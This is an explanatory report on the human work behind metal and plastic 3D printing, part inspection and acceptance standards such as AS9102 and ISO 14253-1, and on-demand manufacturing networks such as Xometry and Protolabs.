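Supports in metal printing hold up overhangs, carry heat down to the plate and keep the part from curling, so their layout affects both the build and the later clean-up. The bracket needs few supports if it lies flat with its pocket facing up. If it stands on its side, it takes up less of the plate, but one wall of the pocket becomes a ceiling that needs support. Software can compare these orientations, though *Optimizing Build Orientation for Support Removal using Multi-Axis Machining* (2021) notes that research on choosing an orientation has mostly ignored how hard the supports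 are to remove.

Loading a printer is physical work with a hazardous material. Fine aluminium and titanium powders can burn or explode, and workers need protection from breathing them in. *Virtual Planning of a Metal Additive Manufacturing Factory* (Shakirov, Quinlan and Hart, 2023) assumes 20 minutes to fit a build plate, 25 to refill the powder and 15 to remove the finished build.

The order of the later steps matters. Workers remove the powder before the part goes into the furnace, because the heat could fuse any powder left inside holes and channels. They leave the part on the plate during stress relief, because the plate holds it in shape until the heat has relaxed the metal. A part cut free too early can spring out of tolerance.

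*Additively manufactured ultra-high vacuum chamber below 10⁻¹⁰ mbar* (2019) gives the heat-treatment schedule for an aluminium part. The part spent two hours at 300 °C while still on the build plate. After wire cutting and bead blasting, it spent an hour at about 500 °C, was quenched in water, and then spent six hours at about 150 °C. Nickel alloys can take longer. The standard treatment in *Knowledge of Process-Structure-Property Relationships to Engineer Better Heat Treatments* (2019) takes about 19 hours in furnaces. The furnaces can run unattended, but someone usually moves the parts between them.

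Hot isostatic pressing is mainly for parts that must survive repeated loading. It can close a pore sealed inside the metal but not one that reaches the surface, because the pressurized gas flows into the pore instead of squeezing it shut. Machining can expose pores. *Additive manufacturing in aluminium of a primary mirror for a CubeSat application* (2025) found pores throughout the optical surface of a printed satellite mirror after machining.

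The printed bracket still has to be milled because it needs accurate faces and a thread. It may also be harder to clamp than the original block, which had flat, parallel sides. For such a simple part, printing adds more steps than it removes.

### Why plastic parts need less work

A nylon bracket made by laser sintering doesn't need many of these steps. The surrounding powder holds it in place, so it needs no supports or plate. The printer also keeps the bed only slightly below the melting point, which limits stresses in the part. In *Deformation and Stress Evolution during Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Semi-Crystalline Polyamide-12* (2025), the target temperatures for one common nylon were 155 to 165 °C.

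After the block of powder has cooled, which can take as long as the build, a worker breaks it open, blasts the parts clean and sorts them. Sorting can be tedious when one bed holds hundreds of small parts for different customers. Some parts are also dyed or smoothed, and someone has to sieve the leftover powder and mix it with fresh powder. The parts rarely need machining if customers accept the wider tolerances of sintered nylon.

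Plastic parts made by extrusion or resin printing still need some of this work because the supports are attached to the part, as Digital Engineering's *The Hidden Cost of Post-Processing* notes. Workers can often snap off plastic supports by hand or dissolve them, which is much easier than cutting metal. Resin parts also need a solvent wash and usually a final cure under ultraviolet light. *What the 2026 Post-Processing Survey Reveals About the Future of AM* reports growing concern about workers' exposure to chemicals during these jobs.

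### Human minutes per printed part

*Informing Additive Manufacturing technology adoption* (Baumers, Beltrametti and colleagues, 2017) analyses a small stainless-steel air blower for a packaging machine. A printing company made four at a time on a plate filled with unrelated parts, in a build that took about 50 hours. Loading and unloading the printer took 180 minutes, but each blower made up only 1.8% of the printed metal, so its share was about three minutes. Removing the supports, improving the surface, washing and inspecting took 37 minutes per blower.

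That makes 40 minutes of human work per blower, and the figure would hardly change whether the order was for one or a hundred, as long as other parts filled the rest of the plate. In the earlier milling example, human time fell from 250 minutes for a single part to about 10 minutes each for 1,000. The parts are different, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But most of the human work in milling goes into preparing a batch, while in printing it goes into finishing each piece, which makes printing relatively attractive for one-off parts.

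Sharing the plate also lowers the cost of each part. Baumers and colleagues estimated about €57 for a blower on a full plate and €448 for one printed alone. Machining and welding the older design cost €91 to €105. A job shop can't normally put 50 unrelated parts in one vice, so sharing gives printing an advantage for a business that receives many small orders.

The assumptions of Shakirov and colleagues allow a similar calculation for two titanium parts, a small hip-implant cup and an impeller, a wheel like those used in pumps. The table is based on one laser melting 30 cm³ an hour, an operator supervising for 15% of the melting time, and a powder refill before every build.

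| Human minutes | Plate of 60 hip cups | Plate of 5 impellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loading, unloading and cleaning | 70 | 70 |
| Supervision | 150 | 310 |
| Support removal | 90 | 380 |
| Inspection | 600 | 50 |
| Total for the plate | 910 | 810 |
| Total for each part | 15 | 160 |

These totals leave out powder removal and machining, and the researchers had not yet tested their model against a real factory. They also assumed a flat 10 minutes of inspection per part, which largely determines the result for the cups.

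A complex shape such as the impeller can be easy to print but slow to finish. A laser can trace a curved blade about as easily as a straight wall, but a worker has little room to remove supports from between the blades. The model therefore halves the removal rate for the impeller, which raises the time for each one from 38 minutes to 75. Internal channels are also hard to finish because they trap powder and have rough walls that ordinary tools can't reach.

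Baumers and colleagues argue that the details of a part's shape don't affect its unit cost, but only if the use of the build plate, the material and the work before and after printing stay the same. For many complex metal parts, the finishing work changes with those details.

### What finishing costs

Published estimates of finishing range from 5% to 25% of a part's cost. For the four blowers on the mixed plate, manual finishing accounted for 25%, compared with 37% for the machines and overheads. The 2026 Wohlers report gives averages of 24% for metal parts and 18% for polymer parts, according to 3D Printing Industry. The gap between metal and polymer may be small because polymer parts are cheaper both to print and to finish.

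*Automatic Support Removal for Additive Manufacturing Post Processing* (2019) gives an older average for metal, with finishing at 8% of cost, running the machine at 63% and material at 18%. *ABC model for cost estimation of custom implants by Additive Manufacturing* has the lowest finishing share, 5% of the $90.95 cost of one custom metal finger-bone implant. Preparation before printing made up 38% of that cost and labour of all kinds 56%, so a part with a small finishing share can still need a lot of human work.

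These percentages also depend heavily on how full the printer is. Each blower needed about €14 of manual finishing whether or not it shared the plate. That is 25% of a blower's cost on a full plate but only 3% when it is printed alone, because printing then costs much more per blower.

Faster printers increase the share of work done outside the printer. Shakirov and colleagues compared ways to spend about $25 million on an impeller factory. Replacing 24 single-laser printers with eight 12-laser machines raised output about 2.4 times, but the factory then needed nine support-removal stations and ten furnaces instead of four of each. Wohlers Associates likewise warns of bottlenecks if a company expands production without expanding its finishing capacity.

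### Warping, collisions and pores

Metal shrinks as it cools and pulls on the layers below, so the edges of a part tend to curl upwards. If the platform drops 30 µm for each layer and the powder is 60% as dense as solid metal, the fresh powder settles at a depth of only about 50 µm. A corner that curls by more than that sticks out of the powder, and the recoater can hit it on the next pass.

A rigid metal blade may then jam or knock the part loose. A flexible blade can bend over the obstacle, but it may pick up a nick that leaves a ridge in every later layer. Layer thickness can differ substantially from the machine's setting, according to *Powder Spreading and Layer Deposition in Metal Powder Bed Fusion* (2026), which can cause further defects. In the nylon experiments, severe warping also obstructed the recoater and ended a build early. Samples near the centre of the bed warped less than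 those near the edges.

Failures are most common with new parts. A failed build easily wastes 10 to 20 hours of printing, according to Additive Manufacturing Media's *How Machining Makes AM Successful for Innovative 3D Manufacturing*. The company it describes runs 80 to 90 jobs a month and rarely loses a first build, even though most of the jobs are new to it. Experience in arranging parts and supports can apparently prevent many failures.

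Reliable failure rates are hard to find. Baumers and colleagues attributed 26% of the blower's cost to the risk of failure, which implies that about a third of builds fail. But they borrowed the failure rate from a polymer printer and warned that it may be wrong for metal. Materialise's *Reduce Scrap, Build Failures, and Costs for Metal LPBF*, a page promoting simulation software, says failed builds often account for as much as 10% of production expenses.

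Simulation can predict some warping before printing starts. In *Data-Driven, Parameterized Reduced-order Models for Predicting Distortion in Metal 3D Printing*, Deo, Khairallah and colleagues (2024) predicted distortion to within 0.001 mm across different machine settings, about 1,800 times faster than conventional simulation. Predicting distortion in new shapes is harder. *FLARE* (2025) introduced a test based on simulated builds of thousands of shapes, in which a model must predict how far each point on the part moves up or down. With a fast and accurate model of this kind, an operator could check many layouts before choosing one.

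Pores are harder to predict because many form by chance. Too little laser energy leaves powder unmelted, while too much can trap bubbles of vapour. Droplets thrown out by the laser can also land on another part and stop the metal there from melting properly.

### What sensors can find during a build

The usual way to find internal pores is to scan the part with X-ray computed tomography (CT) after printing, when it is too late to save it. Sensors inside the printer could give an earlier warning, and researchers use CT scans to check whether those warnings are right.

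Snow, Scime and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Enabled Sensor Fusion for In Situ Defect Detection*, combined visible-light and infrared images with readings from light sensors on a modified commercial printer. Their system found almost all flaws more than 400 µm across. With 95% statistical confidence, it could find flaws about 661 µm across 90% of the time. It often missed smaller flaws, and it raised many false alarms in a test on samples printed where flaws were common. Only 46% of the pixels it marked as large flaws belonged to one, and 44% were sound metal.

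More recent results are better. In *Detection of random porosity using high-resolution in-situ monitoring and AI-based data mining*, Bugatti and Colosimo (2026) mounted an image scanner on the recoater, so it photographed each layer without slowing the build. Their best model was 89% accurate and reliably detected naturally occurring pores larger than about 110 µm. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) and recall (the share of pores it found) were both between 86% and 88%.

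Even a system this accurate could raise mostly false alarms in a good build. Suppose it catches 87% of porous regions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If one region in 100 is porous, about 92% of its alarms will be false. An operator might use such a system to choose which parts to scan, but stopping the printer at every alarm would waste many good builds.

Locating pores from heat alone seems harder. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) summarises ThermoPore, a pair of models that take 200 thermal images of each layer. One model explained 57% of the variation in the number of pores. The other marked where the pores were on a coarse grid, but the overlap between the marked and real areas was only 32% of their combined area. *A spatial statistics framework for detection of build defects* (Wilkinson, Rendell and Barba, 2025) found a correlation of up to 0.68 between light sensor signals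 and pores caused by stray droplets. That is useful for finding suspicious areas but not for approving a part.

Some studies don't check their warnings against real pores. *Machine Learning Modeling for Real-Time Melt Pool Monitoring* (2026) tested a fast classifier on 1,200 images from one experimental session, but nobody had used CT or microscopy to confirm that the "abnormal" images corresponded to defects. Pore size also limits detection. *High-Fidelity Optical Monitoring of Laser Powder Bed Fusion via Aperture Division Multiplexing* (2024) found that none of the optical methods it reviewed could resolve the finest pores that can shorten a part's fatigue life.

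The printer can correct some faults during a build. If a camera detects a bare patch, the printer can spread the layer again before the laser fires. If one part starts to curl, the software can stop printing that part and finish the others. Researchers are also developing controllers that adjust the process as it runs. *Multi-scale closed-loop melt pool control for LPBF via policy optimization* (2026) concerns the small pool of molten metal under the laser, and *Layer-to-layer Closed-loop Switched Heating and Cooling Control* (2025) concerns temperature from one layer to the next. Such controllers could prevent some defects, but they can't repair a pore once several layers of solid metal cover it.

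Other faults need a person to fix them. An AI could recognise a damaged recoater blade, for example, without being able to replace it. *Multimodal RAG-driven Anomaly Detection and Classification in Laser Powder Bed Fusion* (2025) used a language model to diagnose problems and suggest remedies. For a badly spread layer, the advice included maintaining the recoater blade and keeping the mechanism free of debris.

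### Printer farms and automatic powder removal

Extrusion printers are the easiest to run in large groups. A printer farm is a room or factory full of them, with software that sends each job to a free machine. A farm with 100 printers running eight-hour jobs around the clock would finish 300 jobs a day. If removing each part and starting the next job takes two minutes, that is 10 hours of work a day. Some farms use printers that push the cooled part off the bed or swap in a clean plate, which eliminates most of this work and lets the machines keep running overnight.

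People still have to supply the plastic. At the extrusion rate of 29 cm³ an hour given earlier, a printer uses a one-kilogram spool in about 28 hours, so 100 printers need about 86 new spools a day. Five-kilogram spools would cut that to about 17. Someone also has to clear failed prints, unclog nozzles, remove any supports and pack the parts. If 2% of the jobs fail, the farm has six failures a day.

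In metal printing, powder handling is more automated than part handling. Closed systems can suck up unused powder, sieve it under inert gas and return it to the printer, which spares workers much of the lifting and exposure to powder. Solukon, a German company, makes machines that rotate and vibrate a printed part until the loose powder falls out, and its software can calculate the movements from the part's CAD model. Workers still load the heavy build plate, check that the part's channels are clear and maintain the filters.

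In 2019 the printer maker EOS, the carmaker Daimler and the aerospace supplier Premium Aerotec demonstrated a more complete pilot line in Germany. Driverless vehicles and a robot moved build plates between the printer, the furnace, a measuring station and a saw. Standard-size plates suit this automation because the robot can grip each one the same way. The parts cut from the plates have different shapes, which makes support removal and machining much harder to automate. Wevolver's *The Metal 3D Printing Technology Report* lists automated powder removal, support removal and part sorting among the technologies still in development.

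In a 2026 survey by PostProcess Technologies, which sells finishing equipment, 53% of respondents named the time finishing takes as a challenge, according to 3Dnatives' *What Will Change for Post-Processing in 2026?*. Moving staff from finishing to other work was the top investment priority for 52%.

Making a plastic part is nearly as simple as pressing a button if the part has a flat base, no steep overhangs and loose tolerances. An extrusion printer can make a cable clip or a simple machine cover that is ready to use when it comes off the bed. Printed shoes may be close to this too. UL Prospector's *Latest Wohlers Report Assesses Global AM Trends* describes a service from the German start-up Zellerfeld that sizes a $150 pair from a phone scan of the customer's feet. Visible layer lines and an extra half millimetre of length are acceptable in a shoe but not in the seat for a ball bearing.

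## How parts are inspected and accepted

Machines can take most of the measurements needed to accept a finished part, but some important properties, such as the strength of printed metal, are hard to confirm without destroying the part. Aerospace and medical customers therefore often approve the machine, the material and the procedure as well as the design, and many want named people to sign for the result. An AI making parts for its own use could drop the signatures but would still need most of the evidence they are based on.

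### Measuring a part

An inspector may have to check that a part's dimensions are within tolerance, its surface is smooth enough, its material is correct, and it has no hidden cracks or pores. A stylus drawn across a surface measures its roughness in under a minute. A handheld X-ray instrument can identify many alloys in seconds, but it can't show whether a heat treatment worked. A hardness test gives partial evidence of that, and the inspector has to rely on certificates for the rest. LMI Aerospace's *AS9102 FAI Report Guideline* (2020), written for the aircraft-parts maker and its suppliers, calls for both the material supplier's certificate and the original manufacturer's test report.

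The figures below are rough norms for a part the size of the aluminium bracket in the earlier examples.

| Method | What it checks | Typical accuracy | Time per part | Human work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plug gauge | Whether a hole is within its limits | A few µm | Seconds per hole | All of it |
| Micrometer or bore gauge | One dimension at a time | 2 to 5 µm | Under a minute per dimension | All of it, unless the gauge sends its readings to a computer |
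| Coordinate measuring machine | Sizes and positions of holes and faces | 2 to 5 µm | 5 to 30 minutes | Programming once, then cleaning and clamping each part |
| Optical scanner | The whole visible surface | 20 to 50 µm | 2 to 15 minutes | Positioning, and sometimes spraying shiny metal with a matt coating |
| X-ray CT | Internal and external shape, pores | 10 to 100 µm | 15 minutes to several hours | Mounting the part and judging unclear images |

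A coordinate measuring machine (CMM) touches the part at many points with a small ball on a probe and calculates the shape from their positions. Software can write much of the measuring program from the CAD model, and a robot can load the machine if the parts are easy to grip. CMMs are accurate enough that temperature matters. A 30 mm hole in aluminium grows by about 0.7 µm for each °C, so if the part is still 10 °C too warm from milling, the hole will measure about 7 µm too large.

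The probe inside a mill can measure the part, but if one of the mill's axes travels slightly too far, the cut and the measurement contain the same error, and the reading looks correct. A separate coordinate measuring machine (CMM) avoids this problem.

CT scans show less detail in larger parts. *Modeling strength and failure variability due to porosity in additively manufactured metals* (2020) describes scans of metal test bars at a resolution of 7.5 µm. A detector 2,000 pixels wide could cover only about 15 mm at that resolution. For a part 100 mm wide, each pixel would represent 50 µm. A pore usually has to span about three pixels to show up reliably, so the scan would miss most pores smaller than 150 µm.

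### Deciding whether to accept a hole

Suppose the bracket has a 30 mm hole for a ball bearing, with the grade 7 tolerance of 21 µm given earlier. The hole's diameter has to be between 30.000 and 30.021 mm. A reading of 30.019 mm is inside those limits, but the true diameter could be outside them because no measurement is exact.

The usual international rule is ISO 14253-1, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) reproduces. Unless the contract sets another level, a supplier must be 95% sure that the dimension is within tolerance. If u is the standard uncertainty, a measure of the typical error in a reading, the supplier can accept readings in this range:

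lower limit + 1.65u to upper limit − 1.65u

| Standard uncertainty (u) | Readings the supplier can accept | Share of the tolerance left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 µm | 30.0017 to 30.0193 mm | 84% |
| 2 µm | 30.0033 to 30.0177 mm | 69% |
| 4 µm | 30.0066 to 30.0144 mm | 37% |
| Above 5.4 µm | None | 0% |

An optical scanner with errors of 20 µm is therefore too inaccurate to check this hole, though it may be fine for the outside of the bracket. Better measurement also lets a shop reject fewer good parts. If its holes were spread evenly across the tolerance, the shop would have to reject about 63% of them with a measurement uncertainty of 4 µm, and about 31% with 2 µm.

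A customer who wants to reject the hole has to prove, to the same standard, that it is out of tolerance. With an uncertainty of 2 µm, the customer's reading would have to be below 29.9967 mm or above 30.0243 mm. At 30.019 mm, the supplier can't prove that the hole is good and the customer can't prove that it is bad. A reseller can therefore be unable to satisfy its own customer or to send the part back.

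### First-article inspection

Aerospace customers commonly require a first-article inspection, a full check of the first part, before they accept a production run. Most of the industry uses the AS9102 standard, which has three forms. *AS9102C Numbered Explanation* (2025), a set of supplier instructions from the armoured-vehicle maker General Dynamics Land Systems, explains the forms field by field.

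One form identifies the part, the revision of its drawing and the job that made it. Another lists the materials, special processes such as heat treatment, and their certificates. The longest has a line for each dimension and drawing note, with the requirement, the result, the instrument used and the date its calibration expires.

A part that has passed inspection may need another if its production changes. LMI Aerospace's triggers for a new inspection include a new supplier, location, process, tool or material that could affect the part, a changed machining program, and a two-year break in production. Lockheed Martin also requires a new inspection when the programs that run measuring equipment change. Inspecting only the affected features is often enough, but an AI that kept improving its toolpaths could still require repeated inspections.

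Moving a job between similar CNC machines can be much simpler. A checklist from the weapons maker General Dynamics OTS (2018) puts moving a job to another machine of the same model, with an identical program, tools and fixtures, in the same category as clarifying a work instruction. It puts replacing a lathe with a mill in the same category as changing a heat treatment. For machined parts, then, a program and a matching setup describe the process almost completely.

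### Why each printer needs its own approval

A mill cuts metal that the supplier has already tested for strength, but a metal printer forms the solid metal as well as the shape. The strength of a printed part therefore depends on the laser, the powder, the gas flow and the furnace used afterwards.

For spaceflight parts, NASA (2021) requires a record of the qualified process for each printer. How strict the controls are depends on the consequences of failure, how heavily the part is loaded and how hard it is to inspect. After a trial part passes review, nobody may change the drawings, files or production steps without approval from the organisation responsible for the design.

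Before accepting a finished part, inspectors normally review the build log, measure the part and look for flaws on and below its surface. They may also proof-test it under load. A laboratory breaks test bars printed in the same build and compares their strength with earlier results.

NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Equipment and Facility Control* (2021), which the agency renewed unchanged in January 2026, covers the printers themselves. Owners must calibrate the laser optics at least every 90 days and all other systems every 180 days. If a calibration check fails, every part made since the previous check becomes suspect. Moving the printer, updating its software or repairing a critical component suspends its approval until the owner recalibrates it and retests the process. Only certified operators may prepare a build, run it or remove the part.

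These rules could also slow the adoption of smarter printers. NASA's standard doesn't cover controls that adjust the process during a build, like the experimental ones described earlier, so using them needs separate approval. An AI that changed the laser power from layer to layer might make parts that are better but harder to certify.

Medical manufacturers face similar requirements. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns that manufacturers may need to validate a process again when they introduce or change software. Validation can reduce the need to test finished devices, according to ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, but testing usually remains important.

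### The same print settings on six printers

Giving a file to several owners of the same model of printer can show how much the file specifies. *Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Ti-6Al-4V* (Schur, 2023) describes an experiment in which six organisations each printed the same six builds of titanium test bars. They all used the same model of printer, the same settings, powder from a single lot and a detailed written procedure.

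The metal's yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, varied little. On each machine, its standard deviation was between 1.1% and 2.4% of the average, compared with 1.8% for conventionally made titanium. Four of the organisations had their bars treated in the same furnace, and their averages ranged only from 1,095 to 1,123 megapascals (MPa).

Ductility, or how far the metal stretches before it breaks, varied much more. Bars printed horizontally stretched 18% to 30% less than bars printed vertically. For four of the six organisations, the horizontal bars fell short of the required 10% by up to 1.7 percentage points.

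Some of the differences arose after printing. The other two organisations used their own furnaces and got weaker but more ductile metal. One had kept its bars above the main treatment temperature for 4.6 hours instead of about 2.3. The second had cooled its bars faster below 500 °C, which the procedure allowed because nobody expected it to matter. Schur couldn't determine whether the cooling or the printer explained the second organisation's result.

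One printer also left an average of 59 large pores in each bar it made, far more than any of the others. The machine had passed the checks for the study, and its operators had followed the procedure. It ran older software and its laser had the most hours of use, but the cause remained unknown.

CT scans also could not reliably identify the bars that would break early. Correlations between the porosity and ductility measures never exceeded about 0.4. In one bar that broke early, machining had opened pores onto the surface, but the scans could detect only pores enclosed in the metal.

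A later phase of the project measured fatigue life, the number of times a bar can be loaded before it breaks. *Characterizing Mechanical Property Variability in Ti6Al4V produced by Laser Powder Bed Fusion* (Arola, Ramulu and colleagues, 2025) reports that upright bars from one printer lasted an average of 246,000 cycles and those from another 347,000, a gap of 41%. Hot isostatic pressing, the high-pressure gas treatment described earlier, raised the averages to 583,000 and 630,000 and cut the gap to 8%. The treated bars broke at contaminants or brittle spots instead of pores, and the team couldn't tell whether the contamination came from the powder or the machines.

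Other experiments found less consistent strength. Slotwinski, Luecke and colleagues (2018), in *Interlaboratory mechanical property study for Cobalt-Chromium alloy Made by Laser Powder-Bed-Fusion*, compared five laboratories with nominally identical printers. Strength varied several times more between laboratories than within them. Schur's better result was probably due in large part to the detailed procedure. Even in an earlier study of a nickel alloy, NIST, the US measurement institute, sent participants more than the build files. It also supplied a manufacturing plan, drawings with build instructions, and powder.

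The evidence is mixed on whether a part's dimensions depend on the printer or printing method. *The Evaluation of the Trueness of Dental Mastercasts* compared copies of one digital test object made on five printers. The object's balls came out too large on one printer and too small on the other four. But *Dimensional Accuracy and Short-Term Stability of Orthodontic Resin-Printed Models* found no significant difference between three ways of printing dental models in resin.

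Results can also vary within one printer. In *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026), nylon samples from one side of the build chamber were the stiffest, while some near the other side hadn't fused properly. One broke before testing. If a file doesn't specify the part's position in the printer, the part's strength can therefore vary between prints.

### What staff still sign

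Software can number the dimensions on a drawing, run the CMM, compare the results with the limits and fill in the forms. GDLS accepts automated measurement reports if each result is clearly linked to a numbered dimension. Software can also warn of a problem before any part fails. Suppose tool wear makes the bearing hole 0.2 µm smaller with each part, starting at 30.010 mm. With a measurement uncertainty of 2 µm, the readings would reach the lower acceptance limit after about 33 parts, so an alert after 25 would leave time to change the tool.

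In *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor*, Panchal (2026) recommends automating quality paperwork and trend alerts but leaving acceptance, sign-off and decisions about defective parts to qualified staff. Panchal works at a software company, which has little commercial reason to understate what software can do.

When a part is defective, someone has to decide whether to use it, repair it or scrap it, and the answer depends on what the part does as well as its measurements. If a bearing hole is 2 µm too large, for example, the bearing may still work, or it may slip under load. An AI with the full design could probably give useful advice, but it can't make the decision if the contract reserves that for a named engineer.

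GDLS requires the names of the person who verified the inspection report and a second person who reviewed it, followed by a signature and stamp from its own representative. These people can identify themselves electronically, so they don't need to be with the part. Boeing requires suppliers to record who authorised a production change and whether the change requires another first-article inspection. With these records, a bad decision can be traced to someone accountable for it.

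### What an AI making its own parts could skip

Many of these requirements come from a contract or regulation and don't apply to every part. For example, *AFMCI 23-110* bars U.S. Air Force buyers from requiring first-article inspection for products normally sold on the commercial market. A legal requirement can also have a physical purpose. NASA's *Lattices and Additive Manufacturing*, a presentation on the spaceflight standard, tells engineers that "you have to use it" because it is a requirement and "you should use it" to make extremely reliable parts.

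| Requirement | Main reason for it | Risk if an AI skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures and customer approval | Legal or contractual | Little, if an independent check remains |
| Material certificates | Both | The wrong alloy or a poor heat treatment goes unnoticed |
| Narrowed acceptance limits | Mostly contractual | A few more parts don't fit |
| Checking the first part | Both | One mistake spoils the whole batch |
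| Calibrating instruments | Physical | Every measurement contains the same error |
| Test bars after moving or updating a printer | Both | Weak metal looks normal |

An AI could safely relax some checks if later steps would catch any mistakes they missed. Quality Magazine notes that an organisation may accept measurements without narrowing the limits if later inspections or functional tests reduce the risk. An AI building its own gearbox could try the bearing in the hole and replace the bracket if the bearing didn't fit.

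Whether a part is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be bad, how long the check takes and how much damage a bad part would do. If 2% of parts are bad and a check takes ten minutes, checking saves time overall if a bad part would waste more than 500 minutes of work. A bad cable clip wouldn't waste that much, but a bad bearing seat that could wreck a spindle probably would. Even a low defect rate can make a bad part likely in a large assembly. If a machine has 200 parts and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad, there is an 87% chance that at least one is.

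The second reviewer also guards against errors shared by the machining and inspection programs. If one AI misread the hole's diameter as 32 mm and then wrote both programs, the faulty part would pass inspection. A separate system working from the original requirement could catch the mistake, but a second copy of the same model might misread the drawing in the same way. A trial assembly could also reveal the error.

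Fatigue is the hardest risk to manage this way, because a part that will crack after 300 hours can pass a one-hour test. An AI could compensate by making parts thicker, which lowers the stress and makes small pores less dangerous. That would work for a machine frame, where extra weight does little harm, but much less well for a turbine blade, where extra weight adds to the load.

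## How on-demand networks turn an uploaded design into a delivered part

A company can get a single machined bracket without owning a mill or employing a machinist. It uploads a CAD model to an on-demand manufacturing network, accepts a price that often appears within seconds, and receives the part in days or weeks. People still program the machine, clamp the block and measure the result, but they work for the network or one of its suppliers. Software can already place some of these orders, although suppliers can turn them down.

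### From upload to price

Xometry is one of the easiest networks to study because it is a listed company and must publish detailed accounts. It sells parts to buyers and pays independent shops to make them. According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), a buyer starts an order by uploading a CAD file and choosing a material, a finish and any certificates, and the site then shows a price and lead time. Designers can also reach the service from their design software. Dassault Systèmes' *Xometry* describes an add-in for the CAD packages SOLIDWORKS and CATIA, and Onshape (2022) announced an app that gives users of its own CAD program prices and manufacturability warnings.

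Many of these warnings depend on simple measurements of the shape. Suppose the bracket's pocket is 50 mm deep and its inside corners have a radius of 1 mm. A cutter would have to be 2 mm wide or less to form those corners, and it would have to reach down at least 25 times its width, so it would probably bend or break. Software can measure the depth and radius and suggest a 6 mm radius, which a 12 mm cutter can form while reaching down only about four times its width.

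The check can't show whether the part will work, because a bracket with a bearing hole 2 mm too large is as easy to make as a correct one. It also misses some manufacturing problems. Xometry says early warnings reduce the work that such problems cause during sourcing and production, which implies that some are still found after the customer has paid.

In a conventional job shop, an estimator prices a part from its drawing, often while other enquiries wait. Vernon argues that quoting, emails and queues take up far more of the lead time for low-volume parts than manufacturing does. Xometry replaces the estimator with machine-learning models that price each part using its geometry, material, tolerances and quantity, and records of past orders and supplier performance.

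In March 2026 Xometry introduced more personalised pricing and a model that predicts lead times for large customers' machined parts. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the company continuously retrains its models on completed orders and delivery outcomes. The pricing software also estimates how sensitive each customer is to price, so two customers could see different prices for the same part.

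Xometry agrees on a price with the buyer before it has found a shop to do the work. Its marketplace had an average gross margin of 36.0% in the third quarter of 2026, so a $500 order typically leaves about $320 for the supplier and other direct costs. If the only willing shop wants $550, Xometry has to take a loss, keep looking or disappoint the customer.

If half of Xometry's quotes were 20% too high and half were 20% too low, the errors wouldn't cancel out. Buyers would accept more of the low quotes, so Xometry would lose money on more of its mistakes than it gained from. Past orders are therefore valuable to a network because they help it price accurately. A newcomer without them could price parts badly even if its geometry software were equally good.

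### Finding a shop

Xometry had 4,996 active suppliers at the end of 2025, up 17% in a year. An active supplier is one that made at least one product through the platform in the previous 12 months. Xometry's marketing page *Manufacturing on Demand* claims more than 10,000 vetted manufacturers, which may include approved shops that haven't taken an order recently. Xometry also owns Thomasnet, which lists over 500,000 North American suppliers, but Thomasnet is mainly a directory, and the firms it lists don't necessarily accept Xometry orders.

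According to an older account from GE, new suppliers need professional certifications and must let Xometry's quality engineers inspect their work. They start with small orders, and Xometry scores them on criteria including timeliness.

After a customer buys a part, Xometry offers the job to suitable suppliers, who can manage offers in a phone app. It offers repeat orders first to the shop that made the part before. That shop already has the program and perhaps the soft jaws, which could halve the human work on a one-off part. Using the same shop also helps aerospace customers, who may require another first-article inspection if the supplier changes.

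A shop with an idle machine can take orders from the network without paying a salesperson to find customers. Vernon estimates that shops making low-volume parts use their equipment only 10% to 20% of the time, and thinks a fully digital system could raise this to nearly 100%.

That seems too optimistic for machined parts in small batches. Suppose a batch of ten needs 12 minutes of cutting per part, or two hours in total, and two clampings that each take an hour to set up. The machine then spends only half of its time on the job cutting, however many orders are waiting. Pallets that people load in advance could raise that share.

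### Making, checking and shipping

The supplier receives the CAD model and any drawing, then does the job much as it would for a direct customer. Xometry's software sends the buyer progress updates but doesn't need to control the machine, so a shop whose 20-year-old mill has no network connection can still be part of an online network.

Xometry promises to replace parts that don't meet the buyer's specifications, whichever shop made them. Under its standard terms, the buyer has three days to report a problem, though some contracts allow longer. Three days is enough to measure a hole or try a bearing in it, but a poor heat treatment may go unnoticed until the part has been in use for months. A buyer who needs more assurance can pay for material certificates and inspection reports.

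Certificates for a company's quality system are weaker evidence about any one part. Xometry advertises certification to AS9100D, the aerospace industry's quality management standard. This means an auditor has approved the company's procedures for controlling and recording work, but it doesn't mean anyone has measured a particular part. Xometry is also adding AI-based inspection to find quality problems earlier, but doesn't say how many it catches.

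Parcel carriers usually handle delivery. In the third quarter of 2026, Xometry began showing buyers a single delivery date instead of separate estimates for manufacturing and shipping. For an AI planning an assembly, that date is more useful than the machining time alone, because one late part can delay the whole assembly.

### Marketplaces and companies with their own factories

Protolabs, founded in Minnesota in 1999, built its business around its own factories. Because the company knows which machines and cutters it has, its software can check a design against them and generate much of the machining program automatically. Standardising the work makes it fast, and the company offers some machined parts in as little as one day. Standardisation also restricts what the factories can make, as with the 100 mm limit on turned parts described earlier. In 2021 Protolabs bought the marketplace Hubs,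 now Protolabs Network, which sends orders to outside manufacturers with other equipment.

SendCutSend, an American company that began selling custom sheet-metal parts in 2018, may need only a few minutes of human work to make a part. Vernon reports that the company has annual sales above $100 million and about 350 employees. Its software turns a customer's file into machine instructions, schedules the part for production and prepares the shipping label. Workers load the metal sheets, lift out the cut parts and handle them briefly for any later step, such as bending.

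Sheet metal suits this approach unusually well. A laser can cut many customers' parts from one sheet, which spreads the loading time across them, much as unrelated 3D-printed parts share a build plate. Milled blocks usually have to be clamped separately, so SendCutSend's growing CNC business will have more trouble keeping labour that low.

JLCPCB and PCBWay, two large Chinese services known mainly for printed circuit boards, also sell 3D printing and CNC machining to customers abroad. A small robotics company can therefore order a circuit board, a 3D-printed cover and a machined bracket from one supplier. Both services are popular for their low prices, and their staff commonly check files for problems before production.

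| Type of service | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketplace | Xometry, Protolabs Network | A wide range of machines, materials and locations | It depends on a suitable shop accepting the price |
| Own factory | Protolabs, SendCutSend | Fast, standardised production | It can make only what suits its equipment |
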